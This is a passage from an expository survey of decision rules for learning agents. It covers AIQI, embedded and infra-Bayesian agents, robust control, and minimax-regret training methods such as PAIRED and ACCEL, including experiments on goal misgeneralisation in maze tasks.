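Other work changes how the agent learns. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment. It uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to predict the total reward over the next steps for each action, and it updates this mixture on the rewards that followed its earlier actions. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally picks one at random.

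Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's gap eventually stays below any chosen ε with probability 1. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this in every computable environment if ε is below 1/4. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows at most one random choice in 10,000 steps, but this exploration never stops. If one of two buttons always leads to hell, AIQI will press it by chance after about 20,000 steps on average and still count as optimal under the criterion.

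AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from other agents. It learns from another agent's history which action is best if that agent goes on behaving as before, which may not be the best action for AIQI itself. AIXI learns to act optimally from such a history whenever some policy can do so in every environment AIXI considers.

The theorem about AIQI also assumes a form of realizability known as a grain of truth. The mixture must contain the correct predictor of AIQI's rewards, which depend on AIQI's future behaviour and therefore on the mixture itself. AIXI has a related problem because it considers only computable environments but is not computable itself. None of the environments it considers contains an exact copy of AIXI, so it can't correctly model a world in which it plays against another AIXI, or a world that it is part of.

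The usual solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. It avoids the contradictions of Putnam's diagonal argument by answering at random when a definite answer would make itself false. With such an oracle, the list of environments can include agents that use the same oracle and reason about each other. Leike showed that agents using Thompson sampling over such a list learn to play nearly optimally against one another in any unknown computable environment.

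Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, make the agent part of what it predicts. AIXI's hypotheses are about environments that receive its actions from outside, while the new agent's are about whole universes that generate both its observations and its actions. The agent's choice can therefore be evidence about the rest of the universe. If it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, whereas an agent that treats the two choices as independent would defect.

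The universal prior encourages such reasoning because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct universal agents of this kind that satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. They prove that the agents' behaviour converges to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what actually happens but, as with the untried button, can remain wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

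## Infra-Bayesian agents: averaging over hypotheses, worst case within each

AIXI needs a probability for every environment, and a badly chosen prior can determine everything it does. An agent can instead use a set of priors and judge each policy by its lowest average performance under any prior in the set, as in the hybrid criterion from the first section. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, combines this kind of worst-case reasoning with an ordinary prior.

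### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg considered an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People are offered two choices between bets on a ball drawn from the urn. In the first, they can win $100 if the ball is red or $100 if it is black. In the second, they can win $100 if it is either red or yellow, or $100 if it is either black or yellow. Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second.

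No single prior is consistent with both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers red to black must give black a probability below one third, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires that probability to be above one third. How much they value money makes no difference, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

The hybrid criterion, also called maximin expected utility, does lead to both choices. The table uses every possible mix of black and yellow balls and measures utility in dollars.

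| Bet | Probability of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

If the set is narrowed so that the number of black balls is between 20 and 40, the lowest expected payoff rises to $22.22 for black and $55.56 for "red or yellow", but the choices stay the same.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed which axioms lead to this rule. They kept most of the standard axioms of expected utility but weakened the independence axiom. Under independence, someone who prefers one bet to another must still prefer it if a coin toss might replace either bet with the same third bet. Suppose the third bet is on yellow. A coin toss between red and yellow is worth half as much as "red or yellow", and one between black and yellow is worth half as much as "black or yellow",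 so independence would require anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the third bet pays the same whatever happens.

They also added an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a coin toss between two equally good bets is at least as good as either. A bet on black or yellow alone might have no chance of winning, but tossing a coin to choose between them wins with probability one third whatever the mix of balls. Anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of priors. That set is inferred from the person's choices, so the theorem doesn't help someone who is still deciding which priors to include.

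### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be much less specific. For example, it can require every second bit to be 0 and place no restriction on the other bits. The simplest kind of infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that also contains every weighted average of its members. Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* uses the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst environment that fits a hypothesis.

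The agent still has a prior over hypotheses, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The value of a policy π is

*V*(π) = the sum over hypotheses *i* of *wᵢ* × the lowest expected reward of π in any environment that fits hypothesis *i*.

If each hypothesis fits only one environment, this is the ordinary Bayesian average. If there is only one hypothesis, it is maximin.

Kosoy argues for such hypotheses mainly on the grounds that real agents have limited computing power. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, so a real agent needs a bounded version, whose hypotheses are easy to compute as well as simple. The usual defence of Solomonoff's prior, that the universe is simple, doesn't justify this extra restriction. The real world is hard to compute, since it contains the agent itself and many other things at least as complex. A bounded agent with an ordinary prior therefore gives probability 1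 to the false claim that the world is easy to compute. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, quotes Kosoy as saying that such agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An infra-Bayesian agent needs only the weaker assumption that the world has some simple properties that the agent can compute easily and exploit.

Gelb shows how badly an agent can predict when its assumptions are false. Suppose a sequence of coin flips consists of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, and the agent uses Laplace's rule, which assumes the coin has a fixed bias. The first 1,023 flips include 341 heads, so the rule gives the next head a probability of 33%, but the next 1,024 flips are all heads. By the end of that run, the rule gives heads a probability of 67%, but the next 2,048 flips are all tails.

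A false prior doesn't always do this much harm, since the regret bounds for mixtures hold even if none of the predictors is correct. Kosoy and Appel accept that such guarantees exist for prediction, but say that few exist for agents that act.

A commenter on Gelb's post also questions whether an agent must be able to simulate the truth to learn it. Suppose a hidden function takes a network and returns the size of either its largest group of mutually connected points or its largest group of mutually unconnected ones. Both sizes are very hard to compute in general, but the agent can identify the function by asking for its value on one fully connected network. A respondent accepts this but calls such cases contrived, and argues that no practical class of hypotheses will contain an exact description of the universe.

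### Betting against a good predictor

Gelb's main example is a bet involving two yes-or-no questions, with all four combinations of answers equally likely. An opponent called Omega chooses which question to ask, and the player may answer or refuse. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian with a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Whichever question Omega asks, one answer has a probability of at least one half, so Bob expects to gain at least 5 cents and accepts. But Omega can predict Bob's answers and asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if both planned answers are right, which has a probability of 1/4, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

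Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega's choice might depend on the correct answers. For any pair of answers she plans, some distribution in the set gives an expected loss of 47.5 cents, so she refuses to bet.

The example depends on the players being unable to randomise. If Bob tossed a coin after hearing the question, and Omega couldn't predict the coin, Bob would win half the time and gain 5 cents on average. Ingrid would too, because betting would then have the better worst case. Kosoy and Appel use deterministic policies because an agent's source of random numbers may be biased or readable by others. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means Ingrid's advantage over Bob comes partly from the ban on randomising.

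### Why updating needs the branches that did not happen

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its own plan halfway through. Kosoy and Appel's introduction shows this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

- In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
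- In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is 0.5 after tails whatever the agent says. After heads, it is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the best plan includes it. The table compares the two possible answers after heads, averaging over both results of the coin flip.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
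|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is therefore to say "tails" every time. If the coin then lands heads, conditioning each environment in the usual way leaves the agent just as unsure which one it is in, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and saying "tails" earns the reverse. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

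The second number in each sum is the part of the expected reward that comes from tails. It is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent keeps these numbers after seeing heads, it gets the same table as before and says "tails".

For each environment, an infra-Bayesian agent stores a number *b* and a probability distribution scaled down by the probability of what has happened so far. After each observation, the agent adds to *b* the expected reward from the branches the observation ruled out. An ordinary Bayesian can ignore *b*, because adding a constant to the value of every action doesn't change which is best. Under a worst-case rule, *b* matters because it helps determine which environment is worst.

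One drawback is that the agent's beliefs now depend on its rewards and on what it would have done in other branches. A commenter asked why an agent should care about its earlier plan. Kosoy replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, and that both update rules describe what an agent would want its later self to do.

### A regret bound for partial hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that agents can learn with hypotheses that give a convex set of distributions over results for each action. In each of *T* rounds, the agent chooses an action, observes a result and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the chosen action, even if an adversary picks a different member each round in response to the agent's past actions. Several hypotheses can be true at once.

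Each hypothesis has a maximin value, the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis. Regret over *T* rounds is *T* times this value minus the agent's expected total reward, in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis therefore earns nearly as much per round as the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy don't measure regret against the best actions in hindsight, because in some problems with many steps per round such regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

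Their algorithm, E2D, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of results for each action.
2. Discard every hypothesis that has disagreed too much with the estimates so far.
3. Choose probabilities for the actions that keep regret low under the remaining hypotheses, allowing more regret under those that the actions would help to test.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market prices contradict it. The prices keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever. One extra bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Without this bettor, the market might keep predicting a reward of 0.9 from an action that always gives a reward of 0.8, and a hypothesis that guarantees only 0.7 would never contradict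 that prediction.

The regret bound is

regret ≤ 2*T* × dec(ε) + α + 2*T*δ, with ε = √(β/*T*).

Here β limits the total disagreement between the estimates and a true hypothesis, α limits the total overestimate of rewards, and δ is the allowed probability that either limit fails. The decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), depends on the problem and measures how much regret per round an agent may have to incur while its actions reveal very little about which hypothesis is true. If dec(ε) equals ε and there are 100 hypotheses, the regret bound is about 1,360 for 10,000 rounds (14% of the rounds) and 15,700 for a million (1.6%). Hedge guarantees 152 for 10,000 rounds, but it receives the results of every expert, while this agent receives only the results of its own actions.

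Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. It is not tight, but if good estimates are possible, the two results together show which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows more slowly than some power of *T* below 1. For decision problems with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps, regret grows as *H*√(*S*³*AT*), ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as *T*^(2/3).

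The algorithm is not computationally efficient, even though the theory is motivated by bounded computing power. The setting also has no traps, because under a true hypothesis each action's guaranteed minimum stays the same from round to round, whatever the agent did before.

### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles only stateless problems, in which actions don't affect later situations. When given a single distribution instead of a set of distributions, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four tests with two slot machines.

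In another test, the first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, possibly in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always plays the first. The Bayesian agents have priors concentrated on a single extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine.

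A third, more informative test has two machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which machine pays more often, but assumes the worst case about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the action with the highest expected reward.

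| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling did little to help the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this failure, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about 100 times that of a Bayesian with the right prior. An agent that plays the worse machine 99 times has a regret of 39.6.

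The reported figures imply that the dangerous machine has a 1% chance of catastrophe per play. Playing it loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, while avoiding it loses 0.4 in a safe one. Ignoring what it might learn, a Bayesian agent would therefore be cautious if it gave a risky world a prior above 4%. The experiment shows that a prior of 1% can be disastrous, but someone worried about catastrophes could avoid the problem without an accurate prior.

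The last test is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1. The closed box holds $10 if a predictor has predicted that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, taking one box earns 10*a* dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10*a*, so taking one box is better if *a* is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice both above and below this threshold. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is, because the choice can't change what is already in them.

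The agent succeeded because it evaluates whole policies and its model lets the prediction depend on the policy. Worst-case reasoning had little to do with it, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and so had no unknowns to assume the worst about. Kosoy and Appel's theory can also represent such problems without making the environment depend on the policy. It adds hypotheses in which the prediction is fixed and the agent receives an enormous reward for proving it wrong, so the worst case never includes a wrong prediction.

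Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time and that they tested only small sets of hypotheses. Gelb's introductory series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, covers the theory for multi-step problems, including a way to merge detailed states into coarser ones while keeping a guarantee for the original problem.

### AIXI's missing probability

AIXI's prior loses some probability to programs that stop, and researchers usually interpret this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. The prior then represents a credal set, which contains every distribution that assigns the missing probability to some continuation of the history. The Choquet integral gives the lowest expected utility over this set.

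If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation gives 0 forever, just as death does. They can disagree if every reward is positive. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a one-half chance at each step of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if we interpret the missing probability as death. If we interpret it as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

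Treating the missing probability as ignorance also has a computational advantage. For suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below, which isn't generally possible under the death interpretation if rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Wyeth's unproved conjecture about planning might justify it.

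### Is the worst case too cautious?

A commenter on the 2020 introduction objected that in the worst case we might all have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody plans for that. Kosoy answered that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. One hypothesis can put a low upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis fits its experience.

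A hypothesis under which every action has the same terrible worst case may not affect the agent's choice if it has its own weight. Suppose an agent gives 95% to a hypothesis under which action A earns 0.6 and action B earns 0.5, and 5% to one under which anything could happen, including a fatal meteor. The second hypothesis has a worst case of 0 for both actions, so A is worth 0.57 and B is worth 0.475. The agent chooses A, as it would without the second hypothesis. If the designer instead put both possibilities into a single set, A and B would both be worth 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

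This is a good answer to the claim that infra-Bayesian agents must be paralysed by remote dangers, but it also shows how much depends on what the designer averages over and what they leave to the worst case. The agent with the slot machines lost so much in safe worlds because the safe and risky worlds were in the same set. To give each its own weight, the designer would have needed the probability that Aryal and colleagues wanted to do without.

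Another commenter asked why the agent should use the worst case within a hypothesis rather than, say, the best case. Kosoy uses the worst case because it gives a guarantee. If the hypotheses are learnable and one of them is true, the agent eventually earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning gives no similar guarantee. Kosoy adds that minimax regret is a special case of maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

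### Choosing the sets

The designer must still choose the sets of environments and their weights, which looks much like choosing a prior. One critic doubts that infra-Bayesianism escapes the original problem, because useful hypotheses may still need an infeasible amount of detail. Another asked how anyone who can't assign probabilities to environments could justify assigning them to sets of environments.

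Kosoy replies that the designer can start from a simplicity prior that is too hard to compute and replace each of its hypotheses with a manageable set that contains it. The resulting list may not include the exact truth, but it probably includes a set that contains the truth and is narrow enough to be useful. Kosoy also regards the weights as a way to tolerate more regret on complicated hypotheses, as the regret allowances do in a mixture of experts. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound holds for every hypothesis on the list, so it needs no probability for the true one.

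These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. A true set is much easier to find than a true distribution, since a set that allows everything is always true. But such a set gives no useful guarantee, and one that is too narrow may be false, like the bound on the sonar's error in the first section. A simplicity prior also again requires choosing a universal machine. A designer can leave out probabilities that would be guesses, but the guarantee is then weaker.

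### Robust control: a penalty instead of a boundary

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed another compromise between the average and the worst case, called robust control. The decision-maker starts with one model *q*, such as a forecast of inflation, and suspects that it is slightly wrong. The value of an action *a* is

the minimum, over all distributions *p*, of [expected utility of *a* under *p* + (1/λ) × *R*(*p*‖*q*)].

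*R* is relative entropy, a measure of how far *p* is from *q*. An imaginary opponent may choose any distribution *p* but incurs a penalty for departing from the model *q*. If λ is close to 0, the penalty is so large that the decision-maker maximises expected utility under *q*. As λ grows, the criterion approaches maximin over all outcomes with positive probability under *q*.

Suppose a risky action pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while a safe one always pays 0.4. With λ = 1, the opponent lowers the probability of success to 0.46. The risky action is then worth 0.58 including the penalty, which is still more than the safe one. Pure maximin would value the risky action at 0.

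*Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) adds a second penalty, μ times the entropy of *p*, which is highest when *p* spreads probability evenly. The opponent therefore prefers scenarios concentrated on a few outcomes. With μ = 0.4, the probability of success falls to 44%. Concentrating probability on failure reduces the entropy and makes the risky action look worse, but it can't do the same to an action that always gives the same reward, so the new penalty favours the safe action.

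Fudenberg and Mudekereza say that a large enough μ makes the safe action better in this example. But under their formula, the risky action is better for every positive μ when the safe payoff is 0.4. With a safe payoff of 0.55, the safe action becomes better once μ reaches about 0.94.

The penalty has a clearer effect when the decision-maker adjusts λ over time. Suppose a central bank can fix its exchange rate or let it float. If its model forecasts badly under the float, λ rises and the bank returns to the fixed rate. Forecasts then improve, λ falls, and the bank tries the float again. Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that, under some conditions, a strong enough preference for simple scenarios ends this cycle and the bank settles on the safe policy, the fixed rate. This can improve the bank's long-run results, but it leaves the bank worse off if the float would have worked well.

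Robust control must start from a complete model, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world undescribed. The penalty is also infinite for any outcome that *q* gives probability zero, so an engineer whose model rules out a sonar failure gets no protection against one, however large λ is.

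## Trained agents: average tasks or hardest tasks

Most AI agents in use today are neural networks trained on many tasks. They have no explicit prior or list of hypotheses, but their designers' choice of tasks acts as a prior. Training on randomly sampled tasks optimises the average result. Designers can instead search during training for the tasks with the largest regret, where the agent falls furthest short of what is possible.

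### The training distribution as a prior

Suppose half of the sequences in a training set come from a coin that always lands heads and half from a fair coin. Among sequences that begin with two heads, the next flip is heads 90% of the time. A network that minimises logarithmic loss on this data learns to predict 90%, the same probability Bayes' rule gives with a prior of one half on each coin. The network never has to apply Bayes' rule explicitly, because the frequencies in the data already include the prior.

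The same holds for any mixture of sources. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue that next-token training on diverse tasks therefore teaches a network to do approximate Bayesian inference about which task it faces. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tested this on random sources for which a program can calculate the exact Bayesian predictions. Their largest transformer (the type of network behind language models) matched those predictions on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, but not on sequences of 1,024 symbols.

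For agents that act, the usual method is domain randomisation, which draws a new version of the environment, called a level, at random for each attempt. The table shows how this can fail for a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze. In 98% of the training levels, the cheese is in the top left corner.

| Policy | Cheese in corner (98%) | Cheese elsewhere (1%) | Cheese walled in (1%) | Average | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
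|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese, with occasional errors | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.02 |

Average performance favours the mouse that ignores the cheese over the one that looks for it. Maximin can't separate the two policies, because neither mouse can reach cheese behind a wall. Minimax regret selects the policy that looks for the cheese, since failing on an impossible level causes no regret.

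### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second agent

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, connected training methods to the classical decision rules. Sampling levels uniformly corresponds to Laplace's rule, and letting an adversary build the levels on which the agent earns least corresponds to Wald's maximin. Their method, PAIRED, aims for Savage's minimax regret. It trains three networks together: the agent, a second agent called the antagonist, and an adversary that builds levels.

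1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles one at a time.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest reward minus the agent's average reward.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The agent learns to reduce the estimated regret, while the antagonist and the adversary learn to increase it.
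5. The process repeats with a new maze.

If the antagonist's best attempt earns 0.9 and the agent averages 0.3, the estimated regret is 0.6. Both earn 0 in an impossible maze, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. Because faster solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't. As the agent improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

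Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent's policy minimises the maximum regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly respond as well as possible. But training several networks against each other doesn't always reach an equilibrium. The estimated regret can also be far too low. For example, it is zero on a difficult but solvable maze that neither agent has learned to solve.

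In tests on mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for maximin training and 0% for domain randomisation. On a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and agents trained with the other two methods in 0%. Dennis and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot while an adversary pushed on its joints. Once they removed the limits on the adversary's strength, maximin training drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of the run, whereas PAIRED kept the task possible.

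### Tasks whose regret cannot be reduced

Sometimes an agent can't see which level it is in. Suppose an exit is behind either the left or the right door of a dark room, and the agent may open only one door. Any policy has a regret of at least one half in one of the two versions. If the agent's regret in ordinary mazes is 0.3, an adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing the dark room, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent's largest regret is already as small as possible, so practising the mazes would not reduce it.

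Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed experimentally that training stalls in this way. They proposed a stricter criterion that keeps only the minimax-regret policies that also act consistently well on the remaining levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning after ordinary minimax-regret training had stopped improving. The corresponding problem in the first section's payoff tables would be a tie for the smallest maximum regret, which admissibility could help to break.

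### Goal misgeneralisation

The mouse that always goes to the corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares how well average-case and regret-based training prevent this. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one.

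Their first theorem assumes that training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the highest possible, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can meet this condition. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.01, a policy that ignores the cheese meets it. The theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, because it doesn't predict which of the acceptable policies training will find.

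The second theorem concerns policies whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum. If the agent can see the whole level, the minimum is zero, so the policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the regret that no policy can avoid.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three sets of mazes on a 13 × 13 grid:

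- *Cheese in the Corner*: the cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, but can be anywhere in the test.
- *Cheese on a Dish*: the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place during training, but in different places in the test.
- *Keys and Chests*: the agent earns a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

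They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, and tried 0% and 100%. Domain randomisation needed a share of about 10% to produce the right behaviour in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below these shares, agents still performed well on ordinary levels but pursued the dish, the corner or unnecessary keys in the test.

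For regret-based training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two successors to PAIRED, each of which keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. Robust prioritised level replay alternates between estimating the regret of newly sampled levels and training on levels from the collection. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels used for training, and keeps an edited level if its estimated regret is high enough. Both methods estimate regret without an antagonist, as the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level minus the current policy's average reward there.

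In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest version was ACCEL with exact regret values, which a separate program calculated by solving each maze. It was robust in all three environments, even when only 0.001% of the levels were distinguishing.

In Keys and Chests, though, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. When chests are rare, an agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance. The highest reward seen so far is then well below what is possible, so the estimate leaves out most of the regret. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this problem worse by producing more levels with misleading estimates.

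The adversary must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. If the underlying distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Agents trained with maximin didn't perform well on any levels. These results are good evidence for minimax regret over the other two criteria in small mazes, but the version that worked best used exact regret, which is rarely available outside such mazes. Regret-based training also took about twice as long as domain randomisation.

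### Training on the outputs of random programs

A designer who doesn't want to choose tasks by hand could sample them from a universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs, hoping the networks would learn to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. The programs used a language with seven instructions and had 200 memory cells. Each ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

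They trained five kinds of network, including transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Each came in three sizes and trained on 64 million sequences. Larger networks had lower regret, and all of them predicted better than a loose benchmark based on the length of the program behind each sequence. The training also helped a little on other tasks. Transformers became slightly more accurate on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and LSTMs improved most on the random sources described earlier.

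The limits on time and memory make the prior computable, but also exclude most computable sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues add that a universal machine need not give much weight to tasks people care about. They changed the probabilities of the instructions, which raised the share of interesting programs 137-fold. They also proved that such changes keep the full prior universal, as with Sterkenburg's biased coin.

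Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replaced programs with neural networks with random weights. Passing a string of random characters through several of these networks gives it some structure, such as characters that recur more often than others. A transformer trained on the resulting strings did better than chance at predicting each of six simple datasets it had never seen, and sometimes did better than a standard statistical model fitted to each sequence. Larger transformers did better. When trained further on real data, the pretrained transformers also learned faster and generalised better. Bloem accepts the no-free-lunch theorem but avoids its conclusion by assuming that real data come from a computational process with random inputs.

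Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed distribution over programs with one that adapts to the learner in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. In their method, one transformer writes programs and another learns to predict the outputs. They considered rewarding the first for producing sequences that the second predicted poorly, but the first could then earn the reward by adding random bytes. Random bytes are like the walled-in cheese because every predictor has a high loss on them but no regret.

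Instead, a program earns a high reward if learning from its output would change the second network's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Programs that the learner has mastered would hardly change the weights, and random bytes would change them in unrelated directions. Like minimax regret, this criterion concentrates training on tasks where the learner can still improve, though the two are not the same.

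Predictions improved much more slowly with added computation when programs were sampled from the fixed distribution than when they were chosen adaptively. In 164 million programs drawn from the fixed distribution, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but no Fibonacci or geometric ones. The adaptive method produced both within 512 rounds, while the fixed distribution would be expected to take more than 53,000. A learner trained with the adaptive method could also reverse strings almost perfectly after seeing a few examples, whereas one trained on the fixed distribution learned little from examples.

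Neither network trained on natural data, although Cowsik and colleagues used some to choose settings such as the learning rate. The learner's predictions of text, images, music and speech still improved steadily with more computation. Training on artificial grammars worked better for text and code but worse for images and sound, as expected of a narrower prior. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

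*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression doesn't show that a network weights programs by 2 to the power minus their length, because a network could achieve low loss by learning statistical regularities alone. This objection applies to claims that language models already approximate Solomonoff's predictor. It matters less for the experiments above, which are judged by whether the training helps on new data.

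### Small average errors and rare tasks

Even if a training distribution matches the intended prior, training finds the ideal mixture only approximately. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this matters. Suppose a network copies the ideal mixture except after one particular opening, to which the mixture assigns a probability of one in a million. After that opening, the network predicts 50% for each of the next 10,000 bits. On average, each of these predictions loses at most one bit more than the mixture's prediction would, so the expected extra loss over all tasks is at most 0.01 bits, which ordinary testing would hardly detect. But if a source always produces this opening and then continues in a way the mixture has learned to predict, the network's next 10,000 predictions are useless.

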